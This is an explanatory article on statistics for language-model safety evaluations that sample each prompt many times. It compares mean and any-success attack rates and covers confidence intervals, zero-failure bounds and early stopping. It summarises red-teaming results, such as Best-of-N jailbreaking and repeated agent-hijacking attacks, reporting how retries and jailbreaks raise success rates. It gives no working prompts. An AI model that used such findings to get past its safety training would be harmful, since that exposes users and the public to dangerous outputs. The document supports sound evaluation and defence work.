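# Reporting uncertainty when safety evaluations sample many responses per prompt

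## What is recorded when each prompt is answered many times

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model answers prompts it should have refused or redirected. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts and judge whether each answer is unsafe. Some prompts are plain requests for something harmful, while others include a jailbreak, a change to the wording meant to get past the model's safety training. The published result is usually a single percentage, often called the "attack success rate" (ASR).

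A percentage based on one response per prompt can change from run to run, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. The same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for the models it covers, relying on a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Many evaluators therefore send each prompt several times. The repeats give them more data, which they can condense into one rate in several defensible ways. The margin of error depends on which rate they choose and what they want it to describe.

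### The table of labels

If M prompts are each answered n times, the results form a table with M rows and n columns. Each cell holds a 1 if a judge labelled the response unsafe and a 0 if not. The judge can be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model working from written criteria. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 0 or 1. They distinguish it from the "oracle" criterion, which is the correct verdict under the policy at issue. The table holds the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. The field calls an unsafe response a "success" because the attacker succeeded, so a higher number means that more responses were judged unsafe.

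Evaluations vary in how many prompts they use and how many responses they sample for each. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model) describes a test on influence operations with sixteen scenarios and ten simulated conversations per scenario. The results form a table of 16 rows and 10 columns, in which each row is a scenario instead of a prompt and each entry is a whole conversation instead of a single response. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2, an older open-weight model, for 100 answers to each of 50 requests without changing the wording.

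An invented data set makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Two models, A and B, each answer the same 100 prompts ten times, so each has a table of 1,000 labels. Model A gives no unsafe response on 80 prompts. On 10 prompts it gives one, on 6 prompts it gives five, and on the last 4 all ten responses are unsafe. Model B has 70 prompts with no unsafe response, 25 with one and 5 with five. Since the prompts are the same, the rows can be matched:

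| Number of prompts | Unsafe responses out of 10, model A | Unsafe responses out of 10, model B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |

The two models fail on mostly the same prompts. B's five worst prompts are the four on which A always fails and one on which A fails half the time. B fails once on each of the other fifteen prompts where A ever fails, and once on each of ten prompts where A never fails.

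### The rate behind each row

Each row has a per-prompt rate p, the probability that one response to that prompt is unsafe. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as c/n, where c is the number of unsafe responses in the row and n is the total number of responses. With ten responses, the estimate is rough. A prompt with p = 0.1 produces ten safe responses about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so some of A's 80 rows with no unsafe responses could easily come from prompts that would produce one if sampled more times. Likewise, a prompt with p = 0.9 produces ten unsafe responses about 35% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the general point that the spread of observed shares reflects both real differences between prompts and chance variation from a finite number of runs.

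The per-prompt rate also depends on the model, the judge and the sampling settings, not only on the prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings of two Llama 2 models, the average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). But as the temperature rose, many individual prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from a practically zero chance of success to slightly above zero.

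Nearly all the statistics in this field rely on the assumption that responses to the same prompt are independent once p is fixed. Each row is then a series of tosses of one biased coin, with a different coin for each prompt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, state this assumption explicitly for safety testing. They give every harmful query a fixed probability of success per attempt and treat the attempts as independent draws at that probability. The order of the 0s and 1s in a row therefore carries no information, and the count c is enough. This is why six lines can hold all 2,000 labels of the invented data set.

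Responses to the same prompt are independent only once p is fixed. If we pick one of A's 80 unsafe responses at random, and then another of the ten responses to the same prompt, the chance that the second is also unsafe is two in three, although only 8% of A's responses are unsafe overall. This is because the first response is strong evidence that the prompt is one that often produces unsafe responses, not because it affects the second. So 1,000 responses collected this way provide less evidence about a model than one response to each of 1,000 separate prompts would.

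### When the coin-toss picture fails

There is little reason to doubt the assumption when a chat model gets the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time, at fixed settings, unless the provider changes the model partway through or returns stored answers. Other designs violate the assumption or invalidate the formulas that go with it.

Evaluators commonly stop at the first unsafe response to save money, and Nguyen and colleagues' definition of ASR allows for this. Each response is still unsafe with probability p, but the length of the row now depends on the results, so c divided by the number of responses overstates p on average. Suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator stops at the first unsafe response or after ten tries. The average share of unsafe responses is about 69%, because half of the rows consist of a single unsafe response. Stopping early doesn't affect whether a row contains any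 unsafe response, since a row that stopped early already has one. It does cause a problem if someone later wants to relabel the data with a better judge because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, the first judge's signal has already influenced which responses exist.

A more serious problem arises in many automated attacks, where the prompt for each attempt depends on how the model answered the earlier ones. The chance of success can then change from one attempt to the next, so no single p describes the whole set of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn that the formula for independent attempts at a fixed rate may not hold for adaptive attacks. An evaluator can still count the prompts on which the whole procedure succeeded. But to treat runs of the procedure as independent trials with a fixed chance of success, the evaluator would have to rerun it from the start several times per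 prompt.

When a model acts as an agent, using tools such as a file system or a web browser, one attempt can affect later ones through the environment, even if the model has no memory of it. For example, an agent that deletes a file on its first run cannot delete the same file on its second. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the standard formulas as valid when trials are "reset", meaning that earlier attempts leave the external state unchanged for later ones.

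### Four rates from one table

The mean rate is the share of responses that are unsafe, averaged over prompts. The any-success rate is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response among the n sampled. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts gives an unsafe response, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k do. Both probabilities are averaged over prompts.

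Evaluators can count the mean rate and the any-success rate straight off the table. Pass@k and pass^k are probabilities about k attempts, with k chosen by the evaluator, and someone has to estimate them. For a single prompt with rate p and independent attempts they equal

$$1-(1-p)^k \quad\text{and}\quad p^k .$$

Pass@k and pass^k both come from tests of ability, where success is good. Coding benchmarks used pass@k to measure whether a model could solve a task in k tries. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k as a measure of reliability. In a safety test, success means an unsafe response, so a high pass^k indicates prompts that reliably produce one. At k = 1, both measures equal the mean success rate.

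Model A gave 10 × 1 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 10 = 80 unsafe responses out of 1,000, so its mean rate is 8%. It gave at least one unsafe response on 20 of the 100 prompts, so its any-success rate is 20%. Model B gave 25 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 50 unsafe responses out of 1,000, so its mean rate is 5%, and its any-success rate is 30%. B looks safer by the mean rate, but A looks safer by the any-success rate. The standard estimate of pass@10 from ten responses equals the any-success rate. The corresponding estimate of pass^10 is the share of prompts for which all ten responses were unsafe, which is 4% for A and 0% for B.

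All of these figures are correct, and an author could call several of them the "attack success rate". Feng and colleagues use the bare term for a single attempt per query and write ASR@N for at least one success in N attempts. Nguyen and colleagues use the bare term for the share of requests on which any of up to K responses succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the computation. In one case they describe, Huang and colleagues had reported 89% for their own attack, picking the most promising of 392 responses per prompt, and 31% for a rival attack on the same model, using one response per prompt. Those two numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the extra tries.

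The averaging over prompts also has to come last. Putting A's mean rate into the formula for at least one success, with p = 0.08 and k = 10, gives 57%, but the table shows 20%. The formula assumes that A's failures are spread evenly over all 100 prompts, when half of them came from four prompts. Milletarì and Kundu caution against this shortcut, as do Nguyen and colleagues. Avoiding it requires the count for each prompt, which a published percentage alone doesn't provide.

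### What a margin of error refers to

If the evaluators ran everything again, A's mean rate would probably not be exactly 8%. The standard error estimates how much the reported rate would vary, expressed as its standard deviation over repetitions of the evaluation. A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated rate to 1.96 above it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way should contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

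The width of an uncertainty interval depends on what counts as repeating the evaluation. If the evaluators send the same 100 prompts again and collect new responses, only the model's randomness changes. If they start over with 100 new prompts of the same kind, the choice of prompts varies as well. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the questions in the test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the variation from which questions were selected. In NIST's comparison of models on a set of science questions, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

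More responses per prompt help with only one of these targets. If A answered each of the 100 prompts 10,000 times, we would know its mean rate on those prompts almost exactly, but its mean rate on another hundred would remain uncertain, as Milletarì and Kundu explain for benchmarks in general. A developer who reruns a fixed set of prompts after every update to check whether anything got worse can reasonably use the narrower interval. A claim that a model is vulnerable to a type of request 8% of the time needs the wider one, because it also covers prompts that weren't tested.

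The wider interval relies on Miller's assumption that the questions are random draws from a large, unseen "super-population". Safety prompts rarely are, because people write them, borrow them from older sets, and drop the ones that seem dull. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published collection. They judged that complying with one would clearly violate the policy in question, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. A confidence interval around a rate from such prompts can be calculated correctly and still describe a population that nobody meant to study. Sampling each prompt another hundred times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this mismatch.

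## The case for the mean rate over all responses

People who use a chat model receive one response at a time, so the chance that a response is unsafe is a natural measure of what they encounter in ordinary use. The mean rate estimates that chance for a prompt picked at random from the test set. For model A, it is 8%. If users sent each of A's 100 test prompts 100 times, they would get about 800 unsafe responses. The expected total would be the same whether four prompts or forty produced most of them, because it is the sum of the expected counts for each prompt.

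The mean rate also estimates the same quantity regardless of how many responses evaluators collect per prompt. Whether they collect one or a thousand, the expected share of unsafe responses on a prompt is p, and extra responses only make the estimate more precise. The any-success rate, however, tends to rise with the number of responses. If A's evaluators had kept only five of the ten responses in each row, chosen at random, the any-success rate would have averaged 15% instead of 20%, and with a single response it would have averaged 8%. The mean rate would have averaged 8% in every case. Two laboratories that use the same prompts, judge and settings can therefore compare mean rates even if one sampled far more responses per prompt.

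The mean rate reflects ordinary use only as well as the prompts do. Many safety sets consist of jailbreaks, which few users ever send, so the mean over such a set describes what those few users experience. An evaluator who knows how often each kind of prompt occurs in practice can weight the prompts by those frequencies instead of equally.

### Averaging within prompts first

Current practice for the margin of error goes back to Miller, whose procedure has three steps. The evaluator first averages the labels within each prompt, which gives M numbers between 0 and 1. The mean of those numbers is the reported rate. The standard error then comes from how widely the M numbers spread around that mean. With $s_i$ for the share of unsafe responses on prompt i and $\bar{s}$ for the mean of the shares,

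$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}.$$

For model A the sum has four kinds of term:

| Number of prompts | Share unsafe | Distance from the mean of 0.08 | Contribution to the sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.058 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.92 | 3.386 |

The contributions add up to 4.96. Dividing by 100 × 99 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.24 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 12.4%. More than two thirds of the sum comes from the four prompts on which A always fails. If the evaluators had happened to pick two such prompts, or seven, the result would be quite different, and the width of the interval reflects that. Model B has no such prompt, and its mean rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.12 points and an interval from 2.8% to 7.2%.

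Treating all 1,000 labels as separate observations makes the standard error too small, because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. Miller notes that applying the textbook formula for yes-or-no data, $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/M}$, to fractional scores tends to make the standard error too large, and found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models. For A, the formula gives 2.71 points.

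The procedure also assumes that evaluators picked the prompts independently. Safety sets often contain one harmful request in several wordings, or one request inside several jailbreaks, and a model that complies with one version tends to comply with the others. In that case, the unit to average over is the group of related prompts. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, treating passages rather than questions as the unit raised Miller's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, together with the number of questions and the number of groups, if there are any.

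### Prompts with different numbers of responses

Prompts can end up with different numbers of responses because requests time out, money runs out, or evaluators go back to prompts that look interesting. The average can then be calculated in two ways, and *CORTEX* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, defines both for attack tests. One divides total successes by total attempts, so every response has equal weight. The other averages the success rates of the individual cases, so every case has equal weight.

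The response-weighted and prompt-weighted rates can differ widely. Suppose A's evaluators collect another 90 responses on each of the four prompts that always fail, and all of them are unsafe. The model hasn't changed, but 440 of the 1,360 responses are now unsafe, so the response-weighted rate has risen from 8% to 32%. The prompt-weighted rate is still 8%. Weighting by prompt is the better default when the number of responses per prompt reflects the evaluators' curiosity or budget. Weighting by response makes sense when those numbers match real use. If users sent those four prompts ten times as often as each of the others, 32% of the responses they received would be unsafe.

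Miller's formula still works for the prompt-weighted rate, because the extra noise in the shares of prompts with few responses shows up in the spread between prompts. For the response-weighted rate, Dinu and Zeba repeatedly draw whole cases at random, each with all its attempts, and recompute the ratio to see how much it varies.

Neither method helps if the length of a row depends on what the responses contained. For instance, a provider's filter might cut off the worst answers. Dinu and Zeba exclude incomplete sets of attempts and list the reason for each, but warn that the remaining data can still be biased. Stopping at the first unsafe response inflates the prompt-weighted rate. It also distorts the response-weighted rate, because the worst prompts get the shortest rows and so the least weight.

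### Why a lower temperature is a poor way to cut noise

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely next word, which can give a steadier number. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature, and gives two small examples.

Both examples concern true-or-false questions that the model answers in one word. In the first, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The mean score stays at one half, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, this gains the evaluator nothing, because a yes-or-no score that averages one half has a variance of 1/4 at either temperature. Averaging more answers per question could have brought the variance down towards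 1/12 at the original temperature, but it can't at temperature zero. In the second example, the chances vary evenly from one third to 1. Temperature zero moves the mean from 2/3 to 3/4, so the score, however precise, no longer estimates the mean at the original temperature.

The same rounding would affect model A. Suppose each response were a single choice between refusing and complying, and A's observed shares were its true rates. At temperature zero, the ten prompts with a rate of 0.1 would never fail, the four worst would still always fail, and each of the six at 0.5 would either always fail or never fail. A's mean rate would be between 4% and 10%.

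Real responses involve hundreds of word choices, so the rounding is less exact. Some variation also remains at temperature zero. *The Instability of Safety* reports that refusal decisions flip at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. It recommends temperature zero for safety-critical products because behaviour is most stable there. That is compatible with Miller's advice, since a product that runs at temperature zero should also be tested at temperature zero.

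How much a change in temperature shifts the mean rate seems to depend on the kind of prompt. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that prompts that models had answered harmlessly at the likeliest-word setting carried little risk of harmful responses, even at temperature 2. In the one small model whose internal activity it examined, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, features associated with refusal were active less often in the opening words at temperature 2 than at temperature 1. This suggests that raising the temperature is riskier for prompts the model refuses, which usually make up most of a safety test.

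Miller suggests reducing noise by collecting more responses or, where the answer is a single word, by reading its probability directly from the model. The second method doesn't work when a judge has to assess a full written response, so the remaining option is to collect more responses.

### Few prompts, or a rate near zero

Using the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. More lopsided data require more values, and safety data are very lopsided, with most prompts at zero and a few at or near one. The prompt sets are also small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that commonly used jailbreak sets contain 100 to 500 prompts and list studies that used as few as 40.

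Suppose an evaluation has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, the size of Anthropic's influence-operations test. Three conversations in one scenario are unsafe, and all the others are safe. The mean rate is 1.9%, and the standard error is also 1.9 points, because the two are always equal when only one prompt has any failures. The interval runs from −1.8% to 5.6%, even though a rate can't be negative.

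A common alternative is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws sixteen scenarios at random from the original sixteen, allowing repeats, and computes the mean. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. The evaluator should draw whole scenarios, with all their conversations, rather than single conversations. Here the range is 0 to 5.6%, which is at least possible. But more than a third of the redrawn sets leave out the failing scenario, and none can contain a kind of scenario that the original sixteen missed.

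Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), with one yes-or-no result per question. Across these 80,000 evaluations, they counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, which is called its coverage. The 95% intervals based on the CLT had 92.5% coverage with 100 questions and lower coverage with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also had less than 95% coverage.

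Three other methods held up better:

- The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is compatible with the observed share, using the error which that true rate would imply. Its coverage was close to 95% even in small samples.
- A simple Bayesian interval did about as well. It starts by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updates on the data.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% but is usually wider than it needs to be.

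All three need one yes or no per prompt, so they can't use a share such as 0.1 or 0.5. Entering the 1,000 labels separately would again wrongly treat them as independent. All three suit a test with one response per prompt, or a result that counts prompts.

A second experiment by Bowyer and colleagues comes closer to repeated sampling. They simulated reading tests with several questions on each passage, in which some passages are easier for a model than others. The data have the same structure as A's table, with passages in place of prompts and questions in place of responses. One method they tried was the clustered standard error, which for rows of equal length is Miller's formula apart from a factor close to 1. It missed its stated coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each passage its own rate reached the right coverage at every sample size. The simulation favored that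 model, because the passage rates always came from the family of distributions it assumed, even in the later checks where the overall rates did not match its starting assumption. The rates for real prompts may not come from that family.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated evaluations of 15 to 100 items, including some with rare successes. For yes-or-no results, the usual interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time at both sizes. The usual interval's coverage was 17% in the worst combination of rate and size. When the true rate is 2%, about 74% of samples of 15 contain no successes, and the usual interval then shrinks to the single point zero.

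Arawjo also tested scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, as model A's prompt shares can, and included a distribution in which 70% of items score zero. The standard interval, with a small-sample correction, contained the true mean 88% of the time with 15 items and 94% with 100. An interval computed on the log-odds scale, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, and converted back contained it about 95% of the time at both sizes. This interval can't go below zero, and it extends further up than down when the rate is low. For model A, converting the mean and standard error to log-odds in the usual approximate way gives an interval of 4.5% to 13.7%. These simulations had one score per item, and Arawjo leaves validating methods for repeated runs to later work.

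*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which analyses repeated runs on 99 programming problems, recommends bootstrap intervals computed by redrawing whole problems. Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items, and Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. For A, redrawing whole prompts gives roughly 4.0% to 12.7%, and the three intervals differ by little more than a percentage point at either end. With 100 prompts and a rate of 8%, an evaluator can defend any of them. The log-odds version seems the best default because it allows for the lopsidedness with no extra work. With sixteen scenarios, or with failures on only one or two prompts, Miller's interval is not safe to publish.

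The dispute between Miller and his critics is narrower than the titles of their papers suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the CLT for benchmarks with thousands of questions and decline to name a size at which it starts to work. They argue that the alternatives take almost no time to compute (their slowest model took 200 milliseconds) and do no worse on large benchmarks, so evaluators don't need to guess whether their benchmark is large enough for the CLT.

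### No unsafe response in 1,000

Suppose a third model answers each of the same 100 prompts ten times, and every response is safe. The share of unsafe responses is then zero for every prompt, so Miller's standard error is zero, and so is the bootstrap's. Dinu and Zeba point out that a zero-width interval appears whenever all cases have identical values and is not evidence that the uncertainty is zero.

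A more useful figure is an upper bound, the largest true rate at which the chance of seeing no unsafe responses is still at least 5%. If all 1,000 responses were independent and each had the same probability r of being unsafe, that chance would be $(1-r)^{1000}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives r = 0.30%.

Whether 0.3% is a fair claim depends on what the evaluator wants to describe. It is a valid bound on the mean failure rate for these same 100 prompts, even if some prompts have higher rates than others. For a given mean, seeing no failures is most likely when every prompt has the same rate, so unequal rates would make the observed result less likely.

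For new prompts of the same kind, 0.3% is far too low. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen prompt gives at least one unsafe response in ten. The probability that none of the 100 prompts gives an unsafe response, as the evaluators observed, is $(1-q)^{100}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on q of 2.95%. The bound also applies to the mean rate, because the chance that one response is unsafe can't exceed the chance that at least one of ten is. So the mean rate could be as high as 2.95%, about ten times 0.3%.

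Even with the 900 extra responses, no smaller bound is possible without assumptions about how prompts differ. If 2.95% of all prompts of this kind always produced an unsafe response and the rest never did, the mean rate would be 2.95%. Yet 5% of random sets of 100 prompts would include none of the unsafe ones, however often the evaluators sampled each prompt, and the evaluators' set might be one of these. They could claim a bound closer to 0.3% if they had good reason to think that all prompts carry a similar small risk, but finding no unsafe responses doesn't give them that reason.

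Software may give slightly different upper bounds for 100 clean prompts. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper limit of 3.6%, because it leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail. The simple Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a one-sided bound of 2.9%.

### Prompts that the average hides

Critics of the mean rate object that very different models can have the same one. An invented model on which every prompt has a rate of 8% would have the same mean rate as A. Any user who sent one of the prompts to the invented model would run a risk of about one in twelve. On A, most users would never see a failure, while anyone who sent one of the four worst prompts would seem to get an unsafe response every time. Those four prompts may share a topic or a trick that the developer could fix. They may also matter most, if what they ask for is more dangerous than the rest.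 The mean rate does not distinguish the two models, and the standard error gives only an indirect hint of the difference.

A defender of the mean can reply that no single number would do this job, and that evaluators should publish the per-prompt results beside the mean. For A, that would add only four counts. Arawjo's software already reports the variation on each item next to the mean when it receives repeated runs, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* advises evaluators to publish an estimate of how much problems differ along with the score.

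The reply is sound as far as the data go, but people tend to repeat a headline figure without the table beneath it. Even with a fuller table, the mean rate describes the risk when someone asks once, and a person who wants an unsafe answer can ask again. On each of A's ten prompts with one unsafe response in ten, the mean rate is 10%, but a user who sent the prompt those ten times would have received an unsafe response.

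## The case for counting a prompt as failed after one unsafe response

Someone who wants an unsafe answer and can keep asking needs only one attempt to work. Each refusal delays them by only a few seconds. If the answer is dangerous enough, such as a usable recipe for a nerve agent, the refusals before and after it don't matter. On this view, evaluators should count a prompt as failed if any of its responses is unsafe. The any-success rate is the share of prompts that fail by this standard, and for model A it is 20%.

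The view comes from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teamers often want an "existence proof", an example showing that the model can misbehave in a certain way, rather than an estimate of how often it does. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why one example can be strong evidence. Suppose testers reproduce an unsafe response with a procedure that gives a false finding 1% of the time. Kaur calculates that this multiplies the odds that the model can produce such a response by 100. If the behaviour is rare, a clean test barely changes those odds, because a model capable of it would probably have passed too.

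In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an automated jailbreak on 159 harmful requests, trying each one until the model gave a harmful response or the attempts ran out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave harmful responses to 0.6% of the requests when asked once without the jailbreak. With the jailbreak, it gave at least one harmful response to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Repetition explains only part of this increase. In tests on three models with 500 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the original wording did.

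Repeating a request without a jailbreak can often be enough to get an unsafe response. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each at temperature 2, and 83% of the requests produced an unsafe response at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks reported an 88% success rate for the best one on the same model, also from about fifty attempts, but it used a different judge.

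*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, reports tests of repeated attacks on agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks tried to trick the agents into carrying out five tasks, such as running a malicious script. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. Five tasks are too few to show how much repetition helps attackers in general. CAISI recommends testing with repeated attempts for applications where an attacker could also retry using few resources.

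The argument for the any-success rate depends on someone sending the same prompt more than once. When each user asks only once, the mean rate gives the expected number of unsafe answers, however severe they are, so severity alone doesn't justify using the any-success rate.

### One yes or no per prompt

The any-success rate reduces each row of the table to a single yes or no, so the Wilson interval applies directly. If u of the M prompts have at least one unsafe response, the estimate is $\hat{a}=u/M$ and the interval is

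$$\frac{\hat{a}+\dfrac{z^2}{2M}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{M}+\dfrac{z^2}{4M^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{M}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

For model A, u is 20 and M is 100, which gives a Wilson interval of 13.3% to 28.9%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider, at 12.7% to 29.2%. Model B fails on 30 prompts, and its Wilson interval is 21.9% to 39.6%.

The formula uses a sample size of 100, the number of prompts, even though the evaluators collected 1,000 responses. However similar the ten responses to a prompt are, they count as only one outcome. This removes the main difficulty with the mean rate's interval, and the method also works with few prompts. In the earlier example of sixteen scenarios, where only one scenario had any failures, Miller's interval for the mean rate included negative values. The Wilson interval for the any-success rate is 1.1% to 28.3%, a width that fairly reflects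 how little sixteen scenarios can establish.

The prompts still have to be independent of one another. When they come in families, such as several wordings of one request, Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the dependence. Kaur advises against replacing M with a smaller "effective" number in Clopper–Pearson, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

A's interval applies to new prompts of the same kind, with ten responses to each. Collecting more responses per prompt doesn't reliably narrow it, because doing so changes the quantity being estimated. An eleventh response can change a prompt's result from safe to unsafe, but not from unsafe to safe.

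### How the rate grows with the number of attempts

If each response to a prompt has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe response in n attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, this chance is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400, although the model is equally safe in all three cases. An any-success rate of 60% therefore means very little without n.

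Published results also show large increases. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on 5,694 prompts, first with 5 responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents, running each combination of task, model and agent software four times. VentureBeat's figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and cover attempts to hijack the model while it operated a graphical interface. Nguyen and colleagues' figures are for Llama 2 answering unmodified requests, with another language model, Qwen3, judging the responses.

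| Test | Fewer attempts | Any-success rate | More attempts | Any-success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 13.5% | 150 | 27.3% |
| Broadwater and Broadwater, Gemma 3n E4B | 5 | 1.5% | 150 | 5.1% |
| *V³AST-Bench*, all combinations | 1 | 46.0% | 4 | 55.0% |
| VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 | 1 | 0% | 100 | 50% |

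Broadwater and Broadwater also calculated the mean rate, which hardly changed between 5 and 150 responses per prompt. It went from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and stayed at 0.63% for Gemma. But the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen, from 771 to 1,554, and more than tripled for Gemma, from 84 to 290.

As with model A's mean rate, putting one of these averages into the formula gives the wrong result for multiple attempts. For the 46% in *V³AST-Bench*, the formula gives about 91% after four runs, but the actual figure was 55% because the same combinations kept failing.

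Sampling settings also affect the result, even at the same n. In Chouldechova and colleagues' temperature experiments on Llama 2, the any-success rate over 49 responses rose even where the average success rate for a single response stayed flat. Some prompts had gained a small chance of success, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the attempt limit can matter when researchers compare jailbreaks. They tested two methods, rewriting and DeepInception, on the same 50 requests to Vicuna, an older open-weight model. At first, rewriting was allowed up to 25 responses per request, in five separate searches of up to five rounds, and succeeded on 64%. DeepInception was allowed one response per request and succeeded on 32%.

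They then allowed each method at most five responses. Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%, so rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. In each set-up, the two methods' Wilson intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

The number of searches may also help explain the reversal, because Rewriting went from five searches to one when it lost most of its responses. A single search has fewer starting points, and each round builds on earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the full 82-point swing to the number of attempts. DeepInception provides clearer evidence, because its success rate doubled when only its number of responses changed.

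### Four prompts out of 328

A developer can publish an exact count of failed prompts and still leave readers unable to work out how often responses were unsafe. Kaur found an example in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts and considers the result informative.

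But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones, so readers cannot calculate the per-response rate. Kaur considers that rate more relevant to deployment, since users receive individual responses. If one harmful response out of five was enough for a prompt to count as failed, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, and the rate in the sample was between 0.24% and 1.22%. The card adds only that the model failed in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts.

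Publishing the number of harmful responses would have solved the problem. Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator in nine public disclosures about frontier models. None of the nine gave the clustering information a reader would need to interpret a harm rate.

### Stopping early and uneven sampling

Evaluators who want only the any-success rate can stop at the first unsafe response, as Hughes and colleagues did, without changing the expected result. For a model like A, if the unsafe responses come in random order within each row, this would reduce the average number of responses only from 1,000 to about 870, because the 80 clean prompts would still take ten each. The evaluators would also lose an unbiased estimate of the mean rate and most of the information about how often each prompt fails. Stopping early makes more sense when most prompts fail quickly, since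 a prompt with p = 0.5 needs only about two responses on average.

Stopping early also makes the judge's mistakes harder to correct. Hughes and colleagues manually reviewed every response that their automated judge flagged and reclassified the false alarms, but sampling for those requests had already stopped. The success curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 therefore levelled off at high numbers of attempts, which made the jailbreak falsely appear to have reached its limit. Resuming the attempts after each false alarm would have given a better estimate.

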